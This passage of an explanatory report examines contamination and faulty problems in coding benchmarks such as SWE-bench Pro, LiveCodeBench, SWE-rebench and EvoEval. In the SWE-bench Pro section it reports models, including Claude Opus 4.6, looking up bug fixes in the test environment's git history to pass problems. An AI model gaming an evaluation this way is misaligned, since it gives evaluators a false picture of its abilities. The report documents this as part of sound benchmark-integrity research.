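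Older models lost much more. GPT-4's best score fell from 22.4% to 12.9% on the clean problems, a relative drop of 42.5%. This fits the results for GSM1k, the new set of school arithmetic problems, where the leading models also depended least on familiar questions.

A model can fail on a problem even if it saw the fix in training. All ten submissions failed on 30 problems whose fixes were probably in the training data, and in 16 of these the models looked for the bug in the wrong part of the project. A matching fix also doesn't prove that a model memorized it, since the issue may contain the answer. In one problem from Flask, another web framework, the user suggests raising a `ValueError` when a name is empty, and the gold patch does this.

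### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. Scale had designed it to resist contamination. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, it has three parts:

| Set | Problems | Repositories | Source of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Public, under copyleft licences |
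| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Public, under copyleft licences |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code from startups |

A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires anyone who distributes software based on the licensed code to publish their own version on the same terms. Scale expects this requirement to deter companies from training commercial models on copyleft code. But the code is still public, and *AgentSeal*, an audit of where SWE-bench Pro's code appears online, points out that it also spreads through copies of whole projects and through other programs that include it. The audit does not claim that any model trained on these copies.

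OpenAI's interrogation method found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but the cases were much rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified. No model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

Scale also tried to prevent the kind of fault found in the Pylint problem by having experts rewrite the descriptions, add a list of requirements and, where necessary, specify the names that the tests would use. The problems are also larger, with the average gold patch changing 107 lines in four files.

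The best score on the public set still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Better models explain only part of this 57-point rise, about a third of which may come from changes in how evaluators ran the test. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at release, but Scale Labs now lists it at 41.8%. Scale AI's *SWE-bench_Pro-os*, the benchmark's code page, records new results in October 2025 without the original cost limit, and most models in the current table could take 250 steps instead of 50.

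### The second audit

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the public set. An automated filter examined the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 problems. In one review, AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged problem several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the set). In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged problem and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

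OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The audit measured faulty problems, not contamination. It also covered faults that raise scores, such as tests that let incomplete solutions pass. These lenient tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the whole set according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review.

The remaining faults should mostly lower scores, but models still passed many of the problems that have them. The agent review found about 170 problems that were broken for reasons other than lenient tests. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 of the 731 problems, so it must have passed at least about 26 of the broken ones. As with SWE-bench Verified, it could have guessed the hidden requirement or remembered the fix.

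Morph describes a complaint on Scale's code page about a problem from Navidrome, a music server. The requirements tell the model to return an empty value, but the test expects a value with the identifier "1", so a model that followed the requirements would fail. The gold patch passes because it ignores the written requirement, and a model that had memorised the patch would pass too.

Some models could look up a bug's fix during the test instead of remembering it. SWE-bench Pro's test environments included each project's full history, including the later commit (saved change) that fixed the bug. In March 2026, a user of mini-swe-agent, a program that lets models work on such problems, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited this in 21 of 100 problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped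 SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions this way. Such copying inflates scores as contamination of training data does, but it is a separate problem, and evaluators can prevent it. Epoch AI, for example, deletes all later history and blocks internet access when it runs SWE-bench Verified.

Scale responded to the criticism with SWE-Bench Pro V2, a public set of 642 validated problems released on 22 September, according to Morph. That is only 89 fewer than in the previous version, although OpenAI had judged at least 200 broken. Scale must therefore have repaired or replaced some of those problems, or disagreed with OpenAI about them.

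### What developers report now

Some developers now attach warnings to their scores. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it noted that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it disclosed that its checks for memorisation had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version.

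Ganhotra objects that the companies kept publishing the scores, and that OpenAI has not released its verdicts on individual problems from either audit. Without those verdicts, nobody else can recalculate a model's score using only the sound problems. Companies also report results on internal benchmarks, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE, which outsiders cannot inspect.

By November 2026, developers differed in whether they reported SWE-Bench Pro scores. Morph found a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but none for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on the same day as SWE-Bench Pro V2, so its score may not be comparable with the earlier 80.3%.

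OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, which would mean a return to hand-written problems. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the set of 100 problems by freelance engineers, is one attempt. To address the problem of strict tests, it provides extra solutions for nearly half of its problems, and the scoring program has to judge each of them correctly. These include correct alternatives to the reference solution and lazy or deceptive attempts.

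The problems are also hard enough to leave room for improvement. On 80 of the 100, none of the seven models tested earned full marks in all five runs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but with only 100 problems the difference was not statistically significant.

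## Does keeping problems secret, or using only new ones, prevent contamination?

Neither method prevents contamination completely. Secret problems can leak through the people who use them or the companies whose models are tested on them. New problems give stronger protection, because a model cannot have trained on a problem written after its training ended. But few suitable problems appear each month, so a benchmark limited to them is often no larger than HumanEval. The problems also stop being new once developers train the next models.

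### Canary strings and encrypted files

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that benchmark makers put in each of their files. Developers can keep the benchmark out of a model's training data by deleting every document that contains the string. Anyone can later check whether they did by prompting the model to write the string. It is too long to guess, so a model that reproduces it must have trained on a document that contained it.

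BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks from 2022, includes a canary string that lets developers filter the tasks out of training data but doesn't ensure that they do. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training data. A researcher who writes as Jozdien reported in a 2024 forum post that the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce the string.

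Reproducing a canary does not prove that a model trained on the benchmark's problems, because the model could have learned the string from web pages that quote it while discussing it. Failing to reproduce it proves even less, since people often copy problems without the rest of the file. For example, a canary at the top of the HumanEval file would probably not have been copied into the debugging exercise that Yang and colleagues found in StarCoder's training data.

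Encryption can keep a benchmark out of training data even if developers don't filter for it. The benchmark's makers upload the encrypted problems and give the password separately, so a program that collects web pages stores only unreadable characters. But people have to decrypt the problems to use them, and a single user who then uploads a readable copy defeats the protection. Someone is likely to do this with a popular benchmark, given how many copies of HumanEval users have put on GitHub.

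Both methods guard against accidents. A developer who wants to train on the benchmark can ignore the canary or use the password.

### Who still sees a private benchmark?

Benchmark makers can also keep solutions off public websites by withholding some or all of the material. Dai and colleagues keep MHPP's tests and solutions on their own system, and Scale AI withholds two of the three sets in SWE-bench Pro.

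However, testing a commercial model usually means sending every problem description to its developer, and such queries can end up in training data. The developer can promise not to train on them, but the evaluator cannot check whether the promise is kept. The evaluator can avoid this risk with an open model by running it on their own computer.

A benchmark can also leak inside the company that made it. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has an internal benchmark called CursorBench. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's tasks come from real sessions in the editor, are ambiguous and involve several files. In July 2026, Cursor released Grok 4.5, a model it trained jointly with SpaceXAI. According to a footnote in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase accidentally entered the training data.

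Cursor says that this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, but that the exact effect is unclear. It left the model's CursorBench score out of the announcement, removed the snapshot from the data for future models, and said it was working on a larger update to the benchmark. Cursor has since reported a score of 48.6% for Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.1.

Cursor does not say that the benchmark's problems or solutions were in the snapshot. Some tasks presumably require changes to Cursor's own code, and a model trained on this code would have learned its structure and function names. The snapshot may also have contained some of the finished changes. Models had a similar advantage on SWE-bench Verified because their training data included the projects they had to repair.

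The training data also included trillions of tokens of other Cursor data, much of it about how users and AI agents work with code. The benchmark's tasks also come from user sessions, so Cursor has to keep those sessions out of this data, but the footnote mentions only the codebase. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the problem, because both the benchmark and the training data were private.

### Why Cohere published its problems anyway

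Matton and colleagues published all 161 LBPP problems, although they expected them to end up in training data as HumanEval and MBPP had. They considered keeping the set private or letting people use it only through an interface, but decided an open set was more valuable.

Matton and colleagues' main objection to hidden sets is that outsiders cannot look at the problems a model fails. Users have to trust the set's makers that a failure is the model's fault and not the result of an unclear description or a wrong test. Matton and colleagues also mention how quickly developers release new models. They do not explain the connection, but they may mean that a benchmark is most useful in its first months, before many models have trained on it.

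Later events support their point about inspection. Liu and colleagues could find the defects in HumanEval's reference solutions because OpenAI had published the solutions, and OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro's public set because it was also published. The 1,134 problems in the other two sets may have similar faults, but nobody outside Scale can audit them without Scale's help.

The case against publishing a benchmark is that publication cannot be undone. Despite the work that went into it, LBPP gives uncontaminated results only for models trained before its problems spread. An unpublished benchmark with some undiscovered faults may still be more useful than a published one whose solutions are in every new model's training data.

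A compromise is to publish some of the problems and withhold the rest, as Vrdoljak and colleagues did with ExpertCrowd-SWE. Outsiders can then judge the quality of the published problems, and a model that does much better on them than on the hidden ones may have trained on them. But if a set as small as LBPP were split in half, the gap between the two scores would have to be about 15 points to be statistically significant.

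Makers could also keep a benchmark secret while it is in use and publish it when they retire it. Outsiders could then check old results, but too late to correct decisions already based on them.

### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

If leakage were the main reason benchmarks saturate, private ones should last longer. Akhtar and colleagues tested this in a study of 60 benchmarks that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

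The evidence for this is weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been among the 29 highly saturated benchmarks, an exact test would have given p = 0.11. Akhtar and colleagues compared degrees of saturation, which carry more information than a yes or no, but with four private benchmarks they could have detected only a very large difference.

The four may also be unusual. The study included only benchmarks with public documentation and a reasonably current leaderboard, so it left out internal benchmarks whose makers publish neither. Most of its benchmarks were well known, and developers may have worked especially hard to improve their scores on them.

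Saturation is also a poor measure of contamination. The study's saturation index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

S is 1 when the five best models are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. A benchmark counts as highly saturated when S is at least 0.7, which means the gap between those scores is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Because the calculation uses the square root of the number of problems, a set of 500 problems on which the five best models scored between 46% and 54% would have an S of about 0.75. It would count as highly saturated even though the best model still failed nearly half.

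Akhtar and colleagues call this situation stagnation when the models are not close to the highest achievable score, but they acknowledge that stagnation is often hard to distinguish from saturation. They also point out that saturation can be good news. If the best models solve nearly all of a sound benchmark, they may have mastered the task. A private set of problems that never leaked would still saturate as models improved.

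The study therefore provides little evidence about whether secrecy prevents leakage. It does suggest that benchmarks curated by experts last longer, since they were less saturated than others of a similar age. Some, including the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, remained unsaturated after long use. But the comparison is uncertain because the types of benchmark differed in age.

### New problems from programming contests

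*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) relies on dates instead of secrecy. It collects problems from contests on three websites and labels each with its contest date. It tests a model only on problems published after the model's training cutoff, or after the model's release date if the developer has not announced a cutoff.

Contests are a convenient source because the websites need new problems anyway, and thousands of participants would notice an unclear description. In May 2024 the benchmark had 511 problems, 267 of them from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces. Jain and colleagues chose mostly easier contests because models at the time solved almost none of the harder problems. They left out problems with pictures and problems with more than one correct answer.

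The problems have 17 tests on average. AtCoder publishes its tests, but LeetCode hides many of its own. For LeetCode problems, Jain and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write small programs that generate suitable inputs.

The dates also can reveal contamination without access to the training data. If a model has memorised old problems, its score should drop on problems published after its cutoff. The base version of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter code model, released in autumn 2023, showed the clearest drop. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September.

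In the 2025 version of the paper, Jain and colleagues also report that GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems published after November 2023. Codestral, a code model from Mistral, solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

A drop could also mean that the later problems were harder. That probably doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's drop, because other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large, had fairly steady scores over the same months. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder problems were also fairly steady. LeetCode solutions may be more common in training data than AtCoder solutions, since many people discuss them when preparing for job interviews.

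The evidence is less clear for the Claude 3 models. The 2025 version says in one place that their scores dropped sharply after April 2024 and in another that the scores did not vary significantly. The second statement also appears in the 2024 version, which covered fewer months, so it may be out of date. But the 2024 version gives the models' training cutoff as August 2023, which does not easily explain a drop eight months later.

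The new problems also raise doubts about some HumanEval scores. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 60% on HumanEval+ but only 26% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Most models with such a large gap were open models with extra training on instructions. Base models and closed commercial models did about equally well on both benchmarks. Jain and colleagues suspect that the extra training overfitted the open models to HumanEval. Training on synthetic exercises that resemble HumanEval could cause this even if none of its problems leaked.

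A problem published after a model's training cutoff is not necessarily new to the model. Contest authors reuse old ideas, so the model may have seen nearly the same problem with a different story. The announced cutoff may also apply only to pretraining, and the post-training data may be more recent. Using only problems published after the model's release is safer, but leaves fewer to test with.

### How much precision does freshness cost?

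Jain and colleagues divide LeetCode problems into two-month windows of about 40 problems each. They average ten answers per problem, which removes most of the prediction noise. With the variances from Miller's example, a score on 40 problems still has a standard error of about 5 points, and a drop between two windows must reach about 14 points to be significant.

DeepSeek's drop is much larger than that, even allowing for single months having only about half as many problems. But its size is uncertain. The model solved 13.9% of the problems published across all three websites from September 2023 to May 2024, so its score of almost zero for September alone was probably unusually low.

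To compare models, Jain and colleagues combine problems from several months and all three websites. They could use only 349 of the 511 problems in their main comparison because of DeepSeek's cutoff. They estimate that the choice of these problems changes scores by 1 to 2 points, and they advise caution about small differences. Models with later cutoffs have even fewer usable problems.

NVIDIA's documentation lists six releases of LiveCodeBench. The last column shows the minimum detectable effect for the new problems in each release, calculated with Miller's variances and ten answers per problem.

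| Release | Latest problems | Total problems | New problems | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | March 2024 | 400 | 400 | 4.8 points |
| v2 | May 2024 | 511 | 111 | 9.1 points |
| v3 | July 2024 | 612 | 101 | 9.5 points |
| v4 | September 2024 | 713 | 101 | 9.5 points |
| v5 | January 2025 | 880 | 167 | 7.4 points |
| v6 | April 2025 | 1,055 | 175 | 7.2 points |

On the same assumptions, HumanEval's minimum detectable effect is 7.5 points. Testing a model whose training data ended just before one of the later updates is therefore about as imprecise as testing it on HumanEval, or slightly more so. All 1,055 problems together could detect a difference as small as 2.9 points, but only between models that had seen none of them.

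If two models have different training cutoffs, only problems published after the later cutoff count as new for both. Testing each model on all the problems published after its own cutoff would use more problems, but one set might be harder than the other, and the comparison would no longer be paired.

Jain and colleagues proposed getting more fresh problems by collecting them from additional contest websites or by writing a private test set in a similar style. The private set would have brought back the drawbacks of secrecy.

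### LiveCodeBench in 2026

A rolling benchmark also needs someone to keep updating it. In September 2026, *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard run by the model-testing company Vals AI, still described v6 as the newest version of the benchmark. The latest problems in v6 date from April 2025, so all of them are probably older than the newest models' training cutoffs, which would make LiveCodeBench an ordinary public benchmark for those models.

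Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because scores have saturated. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 90.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 89.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 89.5%. The best models solve nearly all the easy problems but still fail some of the hard ones.

Better programming ability probably explains much of these scores, since AI systems have improved greatly on many other tests. Memory may also contribute, because the problems and many solutions have been public for well over a year. The benchmark has no newer problems, so nobody can repeat the comparison that exposed DeepSeek's model.

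### SWE-rebench

Newer rolling benchmarks use repairs to real software, as SWE-bench does. *SWE-rebench*, by Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) at the cloud company Nebius, automated the collection of such tasks. The team began with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python repositories. They kept the pull requests that resolved a single issue, came with tests and changed no more than 15 files, which left about 153,400 candidates.

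The hardest step to automate is installing each project so that its tests run. A language model reads the project's files, writes installation instructions and revises them if they fail. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. The software then runs the tests and keeps a task only if the original fix passes them under SWE-bench's rules. This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, and 294 of those tasks formed the first benchmark.

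Badertdinov and colleagues run every model themselves with the same prompts and simple agent software, so developers cannot raise a score by choosing better software or reporting only their best run. But many of the tasks have had no human review, and expert reviewers had rejected most of the original SWE-bench problems they examined.

To replace that review, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model on the judgements OpenAI had collected for SWE-bench Verified. On 413 examples it had not seen, its judgements were not much better than a simple rule that always gives the more common answer. (The rule's accuracy follows from the published counts.)

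| Question | Trained model | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the issue clear enough? | 79% | 80% |
| Would the fix take more than an hour? | 81% | 76% |
| Do the tests check the fix fairly? | 67% | 56% |

Some tasks in the collection probably have the same faults as those in SWE-bench, because new tasks can still have unfair tests. A recent fix may also belong to a project whose older code was in the model's training data, which would help the model guess hidden requirements.

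The updates in early 2026 show how much scores can change from one window to the next. The news site AI-Radar reported the January results, and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* gives those for February:

| Window | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 (medium) | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 48 | 51.7% | 51.0% | 42.1% |
| February 2026 | 57 | 65.3% | 64.4% | 62.8% |

All three models' scores rose by more than 13 points in a month, although the models themselves had presumably not changed. The February tasks may have been easier. According to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results*, the organisers had also replaced a limit of 80 steps with a limit on the amount of text a model can handle at once, which may have given models more time to finish. These causes cannot be separated using the published scores.

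Comparisons within one window avoid this problem because every model gets the same tasks under the same rules, but they are imprecise. Assuming five tries per task, which is consistent with the reported scores, Miller's variances give a standard error of about 5 to 6 points for the difference between two models. Claude Opus 4.6 led GLM-5 by 9.6 points in January and 2.5 points in February. Neither lead is statistically significant, nor is the change between them.

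AI Productivity draws a stronger conclusion from the February results. The six best models were only 1.3 points apart on SWE-bench Verified but nearly 6 points apart on SWE-rebench, and the article suggests that contamination had hidden the difference. That is possible, but 6 points is only three or four of the 57 SWE-rebench tasks, and scores vary more by chance on a small benchmark, even when models are equally good.

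The organisers have since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports 110 new tasks for March, April and part of May 2026. With five tries per task, these could detect a difference of about 10 points, compared with about 14 for the February tasks. But larger batches take longer to collect, so a new model may come out before there are enough tasks to test it.

By late June 2026, the public collection described by Andriushchenko (2026) in *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard* contained 860 tasks. A test using all of them could detect a difference of less than 4 points. But anyone can download the tasks, and developers can include them in the training data of their next models.

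## Can a small benchmark be enlarged or renewed by rewriting its problems?

Rewriting a benchmark's problems adds little precision to its scores, and it may remove only part of the advantage a model gets from having trained on the originals. The task often stays the same, so a model that has memorized the old solution may still be able to use it. Changing the task enough to prevent this usually changes its difficulty too.

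Rewriting a benchmark's problems is attractive because the originals are now almost useless for testing some models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models before post-training) by letting them keep writing after they had answered a problem. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other problems from the same benchmark. In total it reproduced 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems word for word, with their reference solutions, so deleting the reproduced problems would leave only six to test it on.

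### One problem, rewritten nine ways

Problem 64 in HumanEval asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word. The letter y counts as a vowel only at the end of the word, so `ACEDY` has three. The last five rows of the table come from EvoEval, a benchmark that Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) made from HumanEval in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* The other rows are illustrations.

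| Method | What the vowel problem becomes |
|---|---|
| Translation | The same task in JavaScript |
| Template | Count the letters b, k and o, or any other set drawn at random |
| Rewording | "Return how many vowels a word contains" |
| New story | A speech-training app counts the vowels in a learner's word |
| EvoEval, difficult | The function also has to handle a custom list of vowels |
| EvoEval, creative | Create an alias, using rules about vowels and consonants |
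| EvoEval, subtle | Count only lowercase vowels |
| EvoEval, combined | Return the vowels in the names of planets, in order of orbit |
| EvoEval, tool use | Count each vowel separately, with a helper function that recognises vowels |

Translation into other programming languages is the easiest kind of rewriting to automate. For *MultiPL-E* (2022), Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues wrote programs that convert HumanEval into 18 other languages. Each program translates the function signature, the description, the unit tests and, where needed, the types of the values. It doesn't need to translate the reference solution, because the model being tested writes the solution, so about 200 lines of code per language are enough. A few problems don't translate. Five accept values of any type, which C++ and Rust cannot easily express, and according to *StarCoder* (2023), MultiPL-E leaves out three others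 whose format does not fit. A similar set, HumanEval-X, covers C++, JavaScript and Go.

Translated problems are useful for measuring how well a model writes JavaScript, but they protect poorly against contamination. Training on C versions of HumanEval raised CodeLlama's scores on the Python originals, and a model trained on the Python solutions could presumably use them to solve translated problems too.

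*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) describes generating test problems from templates. The evaluator uses a random seed to fill in new values, tests every model on the same version, and can publish the seed afterwards. The paper calls this a costly and partial defence that does not suit many tasks. Templates probably suit arithmetic better than code. A new number changes the answer to an arithmetic problem, but a model that has memorized the vowel function can solve a new version by replacing one list of letters.

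### Why 1,640 variants count as about 225 problems

Ten versions of each HumanEval problem would make 1,640 problems, but each extra version would add less information than a new problem. A model that fails a vowel-counting problem set in one story will probably fail the same problem set in another.

Suppose the result on each variant has variance σ², and the results on two variants of the same original have correlation r. The average over m variants then has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m, and averaging over n originals divides this by n. Independent problems would give σ² divided by their number, so the variants are worth

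effective number of problems = nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With n = 164, m = 10 and r = 0.7, this is 1,640/7.3, or about 225.

| Variants per original | Total problems | Effective number at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 164 |
| 2 | 328 | 193 |
| 10 | 1,640 | 225 |
| 100 | 16,400 | 233 |
| Unlimited | – | 234 |

The effective number of problems can never exceed n/r. Ten variants per problem would lower the standard error at a score of 50% from 3.9 points to 3.3. Qiu's test was a more extreme case, with 100 mathematics problems made from only 10 templates. The variance rose about twelvefold, close to the tenfold increase the formula gives when r is 1.

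The value of r depends on the model and the rewriting method, and 0.7 is only an example. With Miller's variances, two answers to the *same* problem have a correlation of 1/3. Ten variants of each problem, all exactly as hard as the original, would then count as 410 problems. Ten answers to each unchanged problem would also count as 410, without any rewriting. Variants do better than repeated answers only if they make somewhat different demands on the model.

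### EvoEval

Xia and colleagues had GPT-4 write most of EvoEval's 828 problems. Five sets of 100 problems change the original task, and two sets of 164 only reword it, one making it longer and the other shorter. They tested 51 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

On the five sets that change the task, scores were on average 39.4% lower than on HumanEval in relative terms, so a model that scored 80% on HumanEval would score about 48%. The average drop per model ranged from 19.6% to 47.7%. By type of change, the average drop was 78.1% for combined problems, 58.7% for difficult ones, 50.2% for creative ones, 5.0% for subtle ones and 4.9% for tool use.

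The large drops are weak evidence of memorisation, because many of the new problems are harder than the originals. For 93 of the 100 problems that combine two originals, GPT-4 had solved both originals, but it solved only 50 of those 93 combined problems. Some drop would be expected even without memorisation, because a problem with two tasks is harder than a problem with one.

The subtle set is more informative, because its problems should be about as hard as the originals. A model that reproduces the original vowel function would count the capitals in `ACEDY` and fail. The 5.0% drop is measured against all 164 HumanEval problems, but the 100 originals used for this set were easier than average. Measured against those 100, the drop is 24.0%. Memorisation could cause this drop, but so could a tendency to overlook a small, unusual requirement.

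Models trained to follow instructions scored 3.4% lower on the longer rewordings and 4.0% lower on the shorter ones, while base models scored slightly higher on both. Xia and colleagues suspect that the instruction-trained models had overfitted to HumanEval's exact descriptions. But a 4% drop is fewer than five problems for a model that scores 70%. All the models were also tested on the same rewordings, so a few unclear ones could lower the average.

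Some rankings changed a lot. WizardCoder 1.1 scored 73.8% on HumanEval and 48% on the difficult set, while Phind-CodeLlama-2 scored 70.7% and 22%. The 26-point gap between them on the difficult set is about four standard errors, which is too large to be chance. WizardCoder may have done better because its developers trained it on problems made progressively more complex, so the gap is not necessarily due to contamination. GPT-4 Turbo lost first place to GPT-4, but this change is much less meaningful because only about one point separated them in either ranking.

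### DyCodeEval

In *DyCodeEval*, Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) tried to keep the difficulty constant by changing only the story. A language model proposes a setting, such as banking or healthcare, and invents a meaning for each input. It then rewrites the description, and a validation step checks the result. In one example, HumanEval's problem on the sum and product of a list becomes a calculation with a patient's health metrics, while the reference solution stays the same.

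They tested 18 models, including some small ones they had deliberately trained on the benchmark problems. The table gives pass@3. The model tries the same description three times on each original problem, but gets three different stories for each rewritten one.

| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, contaminated | 82% | 13% |
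| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, contaminated | 88% | 24% |

Contamination raised scores on the original problems by more than 50 points but gave no advantage on the rewritten ones. This is good evidence that new stories can stop small models from benefiting from memorisation. The contaminated models even did a little worse than the clean ones on the rewritten problems, perhaps because the extra training had damaged their general ability. Such damage could also hide a small benefit from memorisation.

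Models that had not been deliberately contaminated also scored lower on the rewritten problems. For the six with published figures, the chance of success in three to ten tries fell by 4 to 15 percentage points, though their ranking barely changed. One possible reason for the drop is that the rewriting model was instructed to leave out worked examples, which most HumanEval problems have. Unless the examples were put back later, the new versions would be harder.

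In the wider comparison, the models' scores on the original and rewritten problems fell close to a straight line. On both HumanEval and MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored higher on the originals than expected from that line, and Chen, Pusarla and Ray suggest contamination as the cause. With more than a dozen models, one outlier could occur by chance, but that is less likely when the same model is the outlier on both benchmarks.

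They also generated the benchmark ten times and found that scores varied little, so the choice of stories adds little noise. Repeating the generation does not remove the data noise, because all ten versions come from the same original problems.

### Memory, difficulty or a faulty rewrite?

As with newly written problems, a model may score lower on rewritten ones because it had memorised the originals or because the new versions are harder. Some of the rewrites may also be wrong.

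As with GSM1k, models that have never seen the benchmark are a useful control. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites an analysis by Xiao and Cheng in which such models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions from HellaSwag, a sentence completion benchmark, than on the originals. Without this control, the drop would have looked like severe contamination.

Clean models are hard to find, so Opoku and Banahene use problems that nobody has published. They write a private set in the style of the benchmark, rewrite it by the same rules, and test the model on both versions. Then

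effect of exposure ≈ drop on public problems − drop on private problems

If a model's score falls by 15 points on rewritten public problems and by 10 on rewritten private ones, memorization can explain only about 5 points of the public drop. This assumes that rewriting affects both sets equally, so Opoku and Banahene widen their margin of error to allow for a mismatch.

Another control is to compare old problems with recent ones. If scores drop on rewritten problems because models memorized the originals, the drop should be larger for old problems. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) uses this kind of comparison, testing two models on original and rewritten problems from two releases of LiveCodeBench.

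Neither control replaces checking the rewrites for mistakes. *RePro* (2026) does this most thoroughly, attaching a computer-checked proof to each rewritten mathematics problem. Many models still did worse on the new versions, though some improved on certain problems. The paper tests whether changes in problem length or number size could explain the drops, and does not treat a drop as direct evidence of contamination.

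HumanEval is small for such an audit. When a benchmark has fewer than 200 problems, Opoku and Banahene use a cautious interval that assumes nothing about the distribution of the results. For HumanEval's 164 problems, this interval would extend about 21 points either way. Even with 200 public and 60 private mathematics problems, their full procedure detected a planted 10-point advantage in only 5% of simulations. Its failure to flag any of five real open models is therefore weak evidence that they were uncontaminated.

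### How much of a leak survives rewording?

Opoku and Banahene also measured how far memorization of a problem carries over to rewordings of it. They trained four small models on 100 problems from GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, then tested them on the originals and on rewordings that kept the numbers and the answer. They used 100 problems left out of the training to subtract its general effects.

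Exposure to the original problems raised scores by 25 points on those problems and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. About 76% of the gain therefore carried over to the rewordings, with an interval from 50% to 113%. One model, StableLM-2-1.6B, gained slightly more on the rewordings than on the originals, so comparing its scores on the two would have shown no sign of contamination.

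In a further experiment on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the researchers reworded the questions but not the answer options. One model gained 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the reworded ones, since it could still pick the option it had memorised. When the researchers reworded the options too, the model's gain on the new versions was 24 points.

A DyCodeEval variant also leaves the answer unchanged, because the old reference solution still passes. A model that has memorised that solution only has to recognise the vowel problem inside the speech-training story. The small models that Chen, Pusarla and Ray contaminated apparently did not recognise the rewritten problems, but stronger models may be better at it.

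### Do rewriting strategies work?

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 rewriting strategies on five benchmarks, none of them for code. They took ten models that had passed three contamination checks and trained each on the benchmark questions. Then they computed two scores for every strategy:

- **Fidelity** is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after rewriting.
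- **Resistance** is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination.

An unchanged benchmark has a fidelity of 1 but may have poor resistance. Replacing it with unrelated questions would do the opposite.

No strategy that preserved the meaning had significantly better resistance than the unchanged benchmark on all five sets. On GSM8K, under light contamination, the unchanged benchmark had a resistance of 0.748, and the best of these strategies reached only 0.768. Strategies that involved writing new questions based on the old ones did better. On ARC, one of them raised resistance from 0.923 to 0.979, but its fidelity was 0.766, which means the clean models' results changed on almost a quarter of the questions.

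Some of those changes came from faulty rewriting. One strategy turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Another replaced a question about the products of a chemical reaction with a much harder one comparing several reactions.

Fidelity is a strict standard, however. Reordering the answer options on ARC, which does not change the meaning of the questions, gave a fidelity of only 0.850. Low fidelity can therefore reflect a model's inconsistency as well as a change in the test. An evaluator who only wants to compare models may not mind if individual results change, as long as the average difficulty and the ranking stay the same.

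Chen, Pusarla and Ray defend rewriting on similar grounds. They argue that newly collected problems may be harder than the old ones, which makes a lower score difficult to interpret, whereas changing a problem's story keeps the algorithm and its complexity the same. Their system can also generate a new version for every test. Each problem has 50 settings with 50 contexts each, which gives 2,500 combinations, and the chance that 100 further versions would all differ from the first is about 96%.

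The reply is partly convincing, because Sun and colleagues tested neither DyCodeEval nor any code benchmark. But generating new stories helps only if models do not recognise the underlying task. Developers could also train on thousands of their own variants, which might teach the model the algorithm behind each problem.

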